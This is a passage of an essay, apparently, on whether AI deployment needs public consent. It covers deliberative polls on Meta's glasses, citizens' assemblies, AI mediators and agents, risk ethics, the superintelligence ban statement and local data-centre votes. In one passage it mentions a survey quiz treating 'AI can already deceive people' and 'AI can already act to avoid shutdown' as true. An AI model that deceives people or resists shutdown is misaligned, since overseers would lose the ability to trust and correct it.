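Support for user control rose by 13 points, while the share with no opinion fell by 8. Much of the rise may therefore have come from people forming an opinion rather than changing one. Support for letting people decide for themselves in public rose by almost nine points, but the average rating did not change significantly. The lab compared participants with the control group only before the event, so its figures do not show how much opinion would have changed without it.

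These figures give Meta little support for setting the rules by itself, since only about 24 percent of participants wanted companies to decide how people use the glasses in public. They are also a poor basis for consent on behalf of everyone the glasses record, because participants could choose wearers, companies, governments, the AI assistant or no rules at all, but not the people standing in front of the wearer. Many participants worried that glasses that were always processing would record people who did not want it, and some thought wearers in shared private spaces should ask first.

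The lab also tested what participants had learned. The share who could pick out a correct description of "frontier AI" rose from 51 to 79 percent, and the share who knew that a hallucination is a model's false or invented statement rose from 38 to 55 percent. Only 13 percent could identify the kind of data that language models use, hardly more than before. Someone deciding whether glasses may send a street scene to a company's model has some need to know what models learn from, though consent doesn't require understanding the engineering.

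One comparison in the glasses report is wrong. The lab writes that the share of Americans who think AI has a positive impact on their lives dropped by 9.7 points between the 2023 and 2025 forums, but its figures from after the discussions are 54.4 and 47.2 percent, a drop of 7.2 points. Two random samples of these sizes could differ by about 7.4 points by chance, so the corrected drop could be chance, while a drop of 9.7 points probably would not be. The figures from before the discussions, which fell from 49.8 to 38.2 percent, are better evidence that Americans had become more negative.

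### Agents and a repealed law

Meta was also one of six companies behind that month's forum on AI agents, with Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Outside groups and academics checked the briefing for balance, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones, but became more open to these if the agent had to get approval before finalising anything. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that helped to vet the forum's briefing, ran a related survey of more than a thousand people in several regions of the world. About eight in ten preferred agents that ask before acting in high-stakes matters, even if that made them slower, according to the project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*.

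The guiding questions in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Both questions assume that companies will offer agents. The non-profit Collective Intelligence Project observed in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* that companies were already deploying them, so decisions were "de facto being made" while the debate went on.

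Only one of the Stanford polls was about a law, Colorado's AI Act. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes the October 2025 poll, which had 273 people in the national control group and 67 in Colorado's. The topics included AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, and the legal responsibilities of the companies that develop and use it. A random sample of 202 would have a margin of error of about 7 points. For the 52 Coloradans, whose law it was, it would be almost 14 points, so only a lopsided result would mean much.

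The legislature replaced the Act in 2026, a few weeks before it was due to take effect. The original, passed in 2024, required companies to take reasonable care with "high-risk" systems. The law firm Davis Polk's summary, *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, describes the new law as narrower and focused on transparency and disclosure. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the bill, a company that uses such a system to make an important decision against someone has 30 days to explain the system's role in plain language. The person can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider. Government Technology reported that a state working group, which started in the same month as the poll, had unanimously backed a framework of this kind. In practice, legislators replaced much of the duty to take care with a duty to give notice. The participants had no power to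 keep the original Act, whatever they thought of it.

### Who chooses the questions

Under Meta's published criteria, a forum topic should be important, involve difficult trade-offs and have several possible solutions that affect "an entire governance category, not just a single product". The last criterion makes sense for a company that wants general principles, but it rules out asking whether Meta should launch a particular product. Meta still decides which topics the public discusses, although it has widened the range over time. One aim of the 2024 forum, listed in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, was to "push the boundaries on the topics that the public will have input into".

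*Big tech driven deliberative projects*, by Malkin and Alnemr, examines deliberative democracy projects commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Outside organisers can limit a sponsor's influence. The Stanford lab publishes the results of Meta's forums, so the company cannot easily hide an unwelcome answer, and an advisory committee checks the briefings. Neither safeguard helps with questions that nobody asks, because a balanced briefing on how glasses should record people contains no arguments against selling them.

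The sponsor also decides what to do with the answers. Meta says an earlier forum, on bullying in its virtual worlds, contributed directly to a new tool that automatically detects abusive speech. But in August 2025, nearly two years after participants in four countries had preferred to limit chatbots to friendly companionship, Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passage. In *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu 2025), Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, starts from this reporting and complains that a small group of people often sets such rules behind closed doors. She is right, but such a group was still in charge at Meta after the company had held three forums with her lab.

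### An assembly that set its own agenda

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how the centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, and the University of Geneva organised an assembly of 40 people in French-speaking Switzerland. In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lot study a question at length and make recommendations or decisions. The federal statistics office supplied 7,000 random addresses. Of the people who received letters, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 offered to attend for four days. The organisers then drew the 40 members by a weighted lottery that brought the group closer to the population in age, sex, education and politics.

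Recruiting by letter gives a more random starting sample than an online panel, but only one in forty people who received a letter volunteered. Volunteers had more university education than the people who only answered the questionnaire, and fewer were on the political right. The lottery corrected the difference in education and part of the difference in politics. A group of forty is too small to measure public opinion, and the organisers did not use it for that.

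The members spent the first weekend hearing from experts and politicians and identifying the issues that mattered to them. On the second, they narrowed these to five and wrote 20 proposals, settling some disagreements by vote. They asked for a federal AI office, a label for work made by humans, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also wanted authors to be able to refuse to let AI use their work. In their opening message they rejected an "all-AI" world and urged that everyone be able to choose whether to use AI. None of Meta's forums produced a demand this broad, perhaps because their participants mostly rated proposals that the organisers had written.

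However, the assembly's sponsor, EPFL, trains AI models, and EPFL professor Marcel Salathé gave the main introduction to AI. One of the 20 proposals calls for lasting public funding for AI research and names EPFL among the recipients. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and 57 percent of questionnaire respondents had high trust in universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 percent for technology companies. Members may well have wanted to fund universities before they arrived. Still, a critic who distrusts Meta's choice of experts should be equally careful about a university's.

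The assembly's members could refuse AI in principle, but their refusal was not binding because the assembly had no formal power. The organisers describe its proposals as a basis for academic and political discussion.

### Whether a sample can consent for everyone

Suppose an organiser fixed these problems by drawing a truly random sample, letting it set the agenda and asking whether a product should go on sale. The philosopher Cristina Lafont would still deny that a "yes" was the public's consent. Deliberative polls are attractive because the sample is meant to mirror the population and the discussion is meant to filter out poorly considered opinions. Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that if the filtering works, the sample no longer mirrors the population, because deliberation has changed the participants' opinions and everyone else has not deliberated.

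In the glasses forum, 35.8 percent of participants supported having no rules for glasses in public before the discussions, and 24.3 percent did afterwards. If the first figure was about right for Americans in general, the second is not, since most Americans have not heard the arguments that changed the participants' minds. If officials simply adopted the second result, everyone else would have to defer to 319 people they had not chosen and could not remove, which Lafont calls blind deference. Voters who disagree with their member of Congress can at least vote for someone else, but people who did not take part in the forum never authorised the participants to decide for them.

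In *Democracy When the People Are Thinking* (2018), his fullest defence of the method, Fishkin argues that a deliberative poll shows what the public would think if it had a good opportunity to consider the question. Most citizens will never have that opportunity on most issues, because nobody can study everything. Officials who want to follow the public's considered judgement therefore have to estimate it, and a representative sample that has heard both sides is a better guide than lobbyists or a snap poll. This defence does not depend on authorisation. To include everyone else, Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in *Deliberation Day* (2004) a national holiday on which voters could meet to discuss the issues before a presidential election.

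This is a strong reason for officials to listen to the results. But what people would agree to after a good discussion is hypothetical consent. The North Carolina law relied on the same idea when it treated a patient's consent as valid if a reasonable person would have agreed after a proper explanation. Such a rule may protect a careful surgeon from a lawsuit, but the actual patient has still not heard the explanation or made the decision.

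Fishkin's supporters could point out that twelve jurors can bind a whole country to a verdict, although most citizens never heard the evidence. Juries have that authority because laws created them, limited the questions they may decide and allowed for appeals. A legislature could give a citizens' assembly similar authority, and some have come close, but none gave it to the people who discussed Meta's glasses.

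Lafont's objection is weaker when deliberation changes little. American opinions in 2023 did not measurably shift on 32 of the 36 proposals, so participants' views remained close to those of similar people who did not take part. But an ordinary poll would then have given much the same answers for less money, and few people would mistake a poll for consent.

Lafont would keep these forums. She thinks citizens can use them to start arguments, for example by showing that informed people reject something that companies or officials treat as settled. The Swiss proposals would suit this purpose well, as would the finding that 73 percent of the glasses participants ended up opposing glasses that start and stop recording automatically. A campaigner could present that figure to Congress or to voters, who could then make up their own minds.

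### AI as a mediator

If the trouble is that most people never deliberate, one solution is to let many more of them do so. Fishkin describes the difficulty as a trilemma between political equality, mass participation and deliberation. An election gives everyone an equal vote but does not require anyone to deliberate, while a deliberative poll offers equality and discussion to only a few hundred people. Careful consultation is also slow. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) cite as a success a public process to rewrite the US rules for allocating donated kidneys, but that process took 20 years.

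Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, discuss a system that some of them had built to make group discussion faster. They named it the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought legitimate decisions come from reasoned discussion. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the winning statements. Members then rank these themselves and criticise the one they ranked highest, and the system revises it. A round takes about fifteen minutes.

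In the experiments, people endorsed the system's statements more than those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. The researchers found similar results with a sample that reflected the British population. The first drafts weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but after the critiques the system gave minority views more than proportional weight, which some people would call fair and others would not. The designers can change this balance by combining rankings differently, so whoever configures the system has some influence over what the group agrees to.

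The simulated election only chooses drafts, which real people then rank, so the process includes an identifiable act of agreement that most consultations lack. But nobody has yet shown that it works for millions of people, and agreement among five strangers on a statement may be weak evidence about whether a product should be released. In principle, a mediator that everyone could use would answer part of Lafont's objection. It would not address the agenda, and people would still need some assurance that a "no" would have an effect.

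### Agents that deliberate for people

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), a team mostly at Google DeepMind, tested AI agents that interview a person about a policy question and then argue on that person's behalf with other people's agents. The team hopes this could let people contribute to many more decisions than they have time for.

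The researchers first had a language model write life stories for a varied set of fictional Americans, then ran 1,000 discussions in which agents playing these characters drafted rules for large groups of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed. This fits Spangher and colleagues' finding that language models oppose proposed regulations far less often than people do. A simulated public of this kind would make nearly any proposal look popular.

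Anthis and colleagues then forced disagreement by asking agents to divide a budget between four safety priorities. They measured an agent's influence by how close the group's budget was to the one its character had wanted. If a character wanted to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent and the group gave 25 percent to each priority, the gaps would be 15, 5, 5 and 15 points. Half their sum is 20, so the two budgets would be 80 percent alike.

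In 5,947 of these discussions, characters got more of what they wanted if they told their agent to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later also had more influence, as did those running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, while those running on Mistral Large had less. Under such a system, a citizen could lose influence because her agent ran on the wrong model or because she had told it to be cooperative. Public comments on federal rules already favour people who can pay for skilled help, and those people could also pay for a more effective agent.

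The experiment with real people involved 746 participants and three procedures. In the first, participants joined a discussion themselves. In the second, an agent represented them. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. Most preferred to take part themselves, and they preferred their own agent to the single model. The agents closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and taking part directly, and 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness.

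Even the people who took part directly each did so with four agents playing the other members, so the experiment did not compare agents with a room full of people, as in the Swiss assembly. Participants also changed their opinions more when they joined the discussion themselves than when an agent spoke for them. Fishkin wants people to reconsider their views by listening to others, so sending an agent to listen instead defeats much of the purpose.

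Whether an agent can consent for somebody depends on what that person has authorised. A patient can let her doctor make later decisions, and a citizen could in principle do the same with an agent, if she knew what it might agree to and could dismiss it. Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could also weigh private information that companies and governments cannot readily share. That might improve the policy, but the citizen would be bound by reasons that only her agent had seen. Invented characters cannot authorise anyone, so a company does not gain anyone's consent by consulting them, however many it consults. The researchers recommend using agents to amplify what people say, not to replace them.

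Some people might be happy to delegate decisions to AI. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, a minority of 38 percent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. But a low opinion of politicians does not give a chatbot the authority to decide in their place.

Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern AI-assisted deliberation well. The software that moderated the glasses forum is a modest example of what they would have to supervise. More than 90 percent of the American participants agreed that it gave everyone a chance to speak, but 20 percent agreed that it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. No election official is responsible for checking whether that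 20 percent was right.

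## Whether AI deployment needs public consent at all

AI companies have not obtained the public's consent through comments, contracts, system cards or deliberative polls, but this is a fault only if they need that consent. Apple sold smartphones without a public vote, and few people think it wronged them by doing so.

### Risks that people cannot decline

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others. An absolute right would rule out most of ordinary life, since anyone who drives to work puts pedestrians in some danger. Hansson therefore lets others override the right if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Pedestrians also ride in buses and ambulances, and traffic laws protect them from every driver, so drivers don't need each pedestrian's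 permission.

AI may or may not meet Hansson's test, which requires that a risk be part of a fair system that benefits the people exposed to it. Some people who bear AI's risks get little in return, such as a plumber whose customer uses an AI agent that posts a false complaint about him. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, the outbreak could kill people who had never been online. Hansson's test does not give these people a veto, but somebody has to judge whether the arrangement is fair to them, and a company that earns money from the risk is poorly placed to do so.

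### New technology as a social experiment

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of using it to know its benefits and risks. Google Glass was experimental in this sense, while a new bridge of a familiar design is not. Releasing an experimental technology is an experiment on society, because even careful developers will discover some of its effects only afterwards. David Collingridge described the resulting dilemma in 1980. People can easily change a technology before they know its effects, but by the time they know them, too much may depend on it.

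Doctors need informed consent to experiment on people, and the engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed the same rule for engineers. Van de Poel thinks it cannot work. It is hard to find everyone a technology might affect, and for a new technology the information they need may not exist. Many of the risks are also collective, so a person who refuses a nuclear plant for herself refuses it for her neighbours too. Suppose that each resident of a town of 10,000 has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of objecting to a plant. The chance that nobody objects is:

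0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045

Martin and Schinzinger suggested that a representative group could consent for everyone else. Van de Poel replies that requiring the group to be unanimous may still be too strict, and that if a majority is enough, it is doubtful whether the result is still informed consent.

He sorted the articles of the Nuremberg Code and two later codes for research on human subjects by moral principle, then adapted them into sixteen conditions for technology.

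| Principle | Conditions for an acceptable experiment |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | No other reasonable way to learn the risks and benefits; monitoring that respects privacy; ability and willingness to change course or stop; containment of risks; deliberate scaling up; flexibility, without lock-in; no damage to society's resilience |
| Doing good | A reasonable expectation of social benefit; clear responsibilities |
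| Respecting autonomy | Information for the people affected; approval by democratically legitimised bodies; influence over the experiment; a way to withdraw |
| Justice | Protection or particular benefits for vulnerable people, or their exclusion; fair sharing of hazards and benefits; reversal of harm or, failing that, compensation |

In van de Poel's framework, approval by democratic bodies replaces individual consent. He worries that a majority might sacrifice a few people for everyone else's benefit, so he adds the rights to influence the experiment and to withdraw from it. He treats all sixteen of his conditions as presumptions that a good enough reason can override.

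AI developers meet some of these conditions better than others. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on the evening of the government's order, which showed that a company can stop a deployed model quickly. OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 resembled deliberate scaling up, although officials had asked for it. But people who don't use a model have nothing to withdraw from, and in most countries no elected body approves a release.

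Van de Poel admits that the line between experimental and ordinary technology is hard to draw. If a parliament must approve a pair of glasses, it might also have to approve hundreds of other products each year. His framework is more useful for deciding what a risky release requires than for deciding which releases are risky enough to face those requirements.

### Power and who authorises it

Seth Lazar's argument applies even if no one is harmed. He has lectured on the "Algorithmic City", his term for the network of social relations that now run through software. Search engines, social media feeds and delivery apps mediate between people and determine who finds whom, and on what terms. Jørgensen (2023), in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, agrees with Lazar that designing and running these intermediaries is a form of governing, and quotes the question Lazar puts at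 the centre of political philosophy: "what gives some the right to govern others?"

Lazar does not think societies should simply abolish this power. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Algorithms and the justification of power* reports his worry that designers now decide society's course in place of its members. In *New Draft*, a summary of a paper on explanations, Lazar adds that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to work out whether those in power have the authority to use it. On this view, companies have to publish how their systems work, but doing so does not give them authority.

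The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, denies that AI creates a new demand for legitimation. As Stone and Mittelstadt report his reasoning, organisations use AI within systems that were already coercive, and AI does not make the coercion more pervasive. They answer that AI can create a new relationship without new coercion, such as the one between defendants and the developer of COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool used in courts. Their answer seems right about courts, though it is less convincing for a chatbot that helps people write letters, whose maker has some influence over them but can't imprison them.

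*A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) argues that people affected by an AI system should have a say in it even if this does not improve decisions, because listening to them is part of treating them as equals. It cites a 2019 experiment by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Participants did not think the algorithm was fairer after learning how it worked, but they did after being allowed to discuss and change the division, even though 80 percent of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that participants may simply have discovered that they could not improve on the algorithm. Even so, the experiment suggests that people value being able to change a decision, and that an explanation is not a substitute.

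### A ban until the public agrees

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The ban would last until there was both broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

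More than 700 people had signed at the launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and the Future of Life Institute counted 134,015 signatures by mid-2026. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Prince Harry. The list also includes former Trump chief strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser.

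The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports the poll behind the statement. Of 2,000 American adults, 64 percent thought either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." He added that the institute had asked, and that people found it unacceptable.

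Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm's own report on its survey of Americans, gives a margin of error of 2.2 points. According to the report, the firm chose respondents at random, though it found some of them through a panel, as YouGov did for Meta's forum. Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI, which included the view of many researchers that it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The 64 percent consisted of 30 percent who wanted nobody ever to build superhuman AI and about 34 percent who would accept it once it was safe.

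The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 percent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. He was counting everyone outside the other 5 percent as an opponent. In the polling firm's report, 16 percent wanted development as quickly as possible or through normal business processes, and the latter describes much of what companies do now.

Many respondents saw both sides. Two-thirds thought solving major scientific problems was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and two-thirds thought losing control of it was a good reason not to. Seventy-three percent supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and 64 percent supported an immediate pause until it was proven safe. Because those figures add up to 137 percent, at least 37 percent must have supported both. They may have wanted a pause first and slow development later, but respondents can't settle the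 terms through a poll.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* reports a later poll in which 69 percent agreed with a ban until there was scientific consensus and strong public support, and 9 percent disagreed. This is good evidence that Americans are uneasy. If the numbers were reversed, the poll would be weak evidence of consent, because the statement does not say who would measure public support or how, and a company could raise its poll numbers with advertising. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who remembered hearing there that the company had to "sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence) or people would not let OpenAI build it.

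Dean Ball, who had helped write the White House's AI Action Plan, objected that people would not like signing any concrete version of the ban. He argued that without worldwide coordination somebody would build superintelligence anyway, and he thought a global body able to prevent this would be worse. Tegmark replied that people had rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour rules are far easier to put into practice.

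Ball's objection also applies to consent. A global body that could stop every laboratory would govern people who had never authorised it, so supporters of the ban would need public consent for that body as well as for the technology.

### Inventions that nobody voted on

An anonymous reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the statement's conditions. Probably none has. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the best-known defence of the opposite default, the policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that people should generally be free to try out new technologies and business models, and that lawmakers can deal with serious harms once someone has shown they are real. The statement would instead make companies wait until people agree.

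Societies have often started requiring permission for technologies that were first introduced without it. American drug companies, for example, need the Food and Drug Administration's approval before they can sell a new medicine. The public doesn't vote on the medicine, but Congress gave the agency its power and can change that power, which is close to van de Poel's condition of democratic approval. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, nearly three-quarters of respondents wanted similar rules for AI, with extensive testing before deployment.

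Drug approval also shows how delay can both protect and harm patients. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for more evidence. In other countries the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Congress then tightened the rules, and the economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the stricter law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and cost patients more than it saved them. Other economists have disputed his estimate. If AI speeds up medical research, a year spent organising a vote could likewise lead to deaths, and nobody could identify the people who died because of the delay. This is a good reason to make procedures fast and exempt trivial products, but it doesn't justify releasing something as harmful as thalidomide.

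Another defence of the present system is that elected governments already have the public's authority and may choose not to regulate. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. Trump won the election and repealed the order on his first day in office, so his supporters can argue that voters had a chance to decide the matter.

An election can provide some public consent to AI deployment, but how much depends on what the voters were deciding. Stone and Mittelstadt draw on the philosopher Niko Kolodny, for whom representatives have to be answerable to the people. Candidates need to make clear proposals, voters need enough information to judge them, and people must be able to contest what their representatives do afterwards. A line in a platform meets the first requirement for one executive order, but not for a model that turned out, eighteen months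 later, to be exceptionally good at hacking.

Choosing not to regulate AI is also different from never deciding whether to. The US Senate plainly made a decision in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The lack of a general federal AI law is harder to interpret, because it could reflect satisfaction, deadlock or successful lobbying. The European Union passed an AI Act in 2024 that bans some uses and regulates others. Europeans who dislike the Act can still recognise it as a choice their institutions made for them.

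### Whether the public knows enough

Critics of public control also doubt that people understand AI well enough to decide about it. When Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do, fewer than half knew that it can deceive people. Better-informed respondents were more cautious. Among those with high scores, 79 percent considered the possible extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of those with low scores.

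The quiz may exaggerate this pattern because it counted "AI can already deceive people" and "AI can already act to avoid shutdown" as correct answers, which gave people who were already worried an advantage. People who called themselves advanced or expert were more open to unrestricted development, as were people who work in AI, so it is hard to say which group's opinion is the informed one.

Stone and Mittelstadt think the objection fails because the public can set limits and leave technical decisions to experts, just as legislatures let insurers set premiums. This division works less well when experts disagree about what the limits should protect against.

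Himmelreich also argues that involving more people in more decisions about AI duplicates existing institutions, uses up resources in ways that lead to injustice, and creates moral blind spots of its own. He thinks it is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt people to demand it. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reply that eight common arguments against democratising AI rest on misconceptions, though they accept that democratisation may have drawbacks.

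Himmelreich wants administrative and executive bodies to become more democratic, so he is not defending the companies. He could accept van de Poel's requirement of approval by such bodies. The imbalance in comments on air pollution and banking rules shows how much those bodies would have to change before the public could rely on them.

### What people would accept, or should

If actual consent is hard to get, a company or government might argue that reasonable people would agree if asked properly. John Rawls gave this idea its most influential modern form. He held that political power is legitimate when its holders follow a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. Reuben Binns has suggested a similar standard for decisions by algorithms.

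Stone and Mittelstadt reply that Rawls designed the standard for basic matters such as free speech and equal political rights, on which reasonable people largely agree. It does not settle more specific questions. For example, a program that predicts reoffending will make mistakes, and somebody has to decide how many people a court may wrongly jail to avoid wrongly releasing one. Reasonable people disagree about that number, so no answer would be acceptable to all of them.

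The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a more basic objection in 1973, when he wrote of a hypothetical contract that "it is no contract at all". In his example, he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he did not know its value, but on Tuesday he learns that it is worth far more. Nobody can make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the ground that he would have agreed on Monday. Hypothetical consent is still useful for criticism, since a use of AI that no reasonable person would accept is one there is strong reason to forbid. But it is a poor justification for deploying a product, because a company can always imagine a reasonable person who likes it.

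Estlund's normative consent relies on what people ought to agree to. In *Democratic Authority* he imagines a flight attendant who takes charge after a crash and tells a passenger to help the injured. The passenger refuses. Estlund thinks the refusal is wrong and therefore has no effect, so she has the same authority over him as if he had agreed.

Even if AI would cure diseases and people would be wrong to refuse it, their refusal might still count. The flight attendant's case is different because she faces an emergency that everyone can see and gains nothing by giving orders. A wrongful refusal can also keep its force. If Carol had refused to give her twin a kidney, many people would have blamed her, but the surgeons still could not have taken it. Estlund uses the idea that wrongful refusals don't count to explain why citizens must obey democratic laws. If his argument works, it gives authority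 over AI to legislatures, and developers would still need their permission.

### Size and irreversibility

Companies also introduced autocomplete, an AI feature that suggests the next word as someone types, without asking the public. It may have changed how people write in ways that nobody predicted. But its main effects fall on the person typing, who can ignore it or switch it off, and a company that finds a serious fault can withdraw it. Consumer law and the user's own choice are therefore enough, without public consent.

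A system able to do most office work at a fraction of the cost would differ in nearly every respect. A bookkeeper who refused to use it would still have to compete with it. After a few years, firms would have closed departments and young people would have stopped training for the work, so a later government could not restore what the system had replaced just by switching it off. The effects would also cross borders, and Congress could consent for Americans but not for people in the Philippines whose call centres closed.

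Larger effects don't by themselves settle the matter, because the benefits grow too and delay becomes more expensive. Irreversibility makes a clearer difference. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and more information is on its way, waiting has a value of its own. Suppose that a system has a 90 percent chance of producing benefits worth 100 and a 10 percent chance of doing damage worth 600. Waiting a year would cost 10 and reveal which it is. The expected results are:

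Release now: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 30

Wait, and release only if it is safe: 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80

If the developer could withdraw the system early enough to limit the damage to 50, releasing it now would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85, which is better than waiting.

This calculation supports caution but not consent, since a prudent dictator could do it too. Consent matters because somebody has to choose the numbers. The gain of 100 may go mostly to shareholders and patients, while the loss of 600 may fall on bookkeepers or people not yet born. No expert can say how many lost careers a faster cure is worth. A private company that chooses for everyone is making the kind of decision that democracies normally leave to elected bodies.

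Between the extremes, the procedure can become stricter by degrees. In *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions*, Dekker, Bredeweg, van de Poel and colleagues (2025) adapt van de Poel's conditions to AI in schools. They recommend step-by-step testing for tools that leave the teacher in control, and would require it for tools to which the teacher hands over oversight. If early trials showed that a tool was making schools dependent on it, an ethics committee might have to refer the decision to a public body. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) also think that democratic processes are particularly valuable for decisions that affect a whole society, but they warn that a binding vote by poorly informed people may commit everyone to a bad decision.

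A graded approach requires knowing in advance which releases will have large effects. But AI may change economies through hundreds of updates, each only slightly better than the last. A legislature that judged each update separately might never find one that needed public consent.

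## Procedures in which the public can refuse

Procedures that let the public refuse differ in who decides, whom the decision binds and how quickly a refusal takes effect. In the autumn of 2026 the most prominent were local votes on data centres, the buildings that house the computers companies use to train and run AI models.

### Votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the industry lost on all but one, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them (Bonatesta, *Voters favored limiting data center development*, Ballotpedia, 2026) and rejected 13 that would have helped developers (Giella, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*, 2026). The exception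 was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

Five of the approved measures were complete bans, and another twelve were partial, such as bans on data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that some towns in Illinois and one in New Jersey voted on advisory questions, which did not bind their councils. In Janesville, Wisconsin, voters required the city to hold a vote before it approves any development worth more than $450 million on one large industrial site.

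Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives. So the people who wanted to refuse had often written the question themselves, which participants in Meta's forums could not do.

A refusal does not always take effect, as residents of Trenton, Ohio, are finding out. In 2025 the city changed its zoning rules to allow data centres, and in December it certified that the developer Prologis could build one. The planned data centre would draw 250 megawatts, and residents proposed a ban on any that draw more than 25. Ohio's Supreme Court ordered the council to put the ban to a vote, according to Bot Mutiny's *Alhambra and Emporia Put Data Center Bans on the November 3 Ballot* (2026). About 80 percent of voters supported it.

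Nine days after the vote, Prologis sued the city. It argues that it has a vested right to finish the project because it held valid permits and had already spent more than $42 million. Construction was still under way four days later (Knobel, 2026, *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions*). The city says it will defend the ban, but some residents have asked to join the case because they don't trust it to. Their lawyers argue that the city and the developer "actually share a common goal" (Nissley, 2026, *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer’s challenge*).

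The vested rights rule has a sensible purpose, since few people would build if the next election could cancel their permit. But it means that residents have to refuse before construction starts. In Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, the planning commission approved a data centre on 12 November under the old zoning rules, because the developers had applied before the city adopted stricter ones in October.

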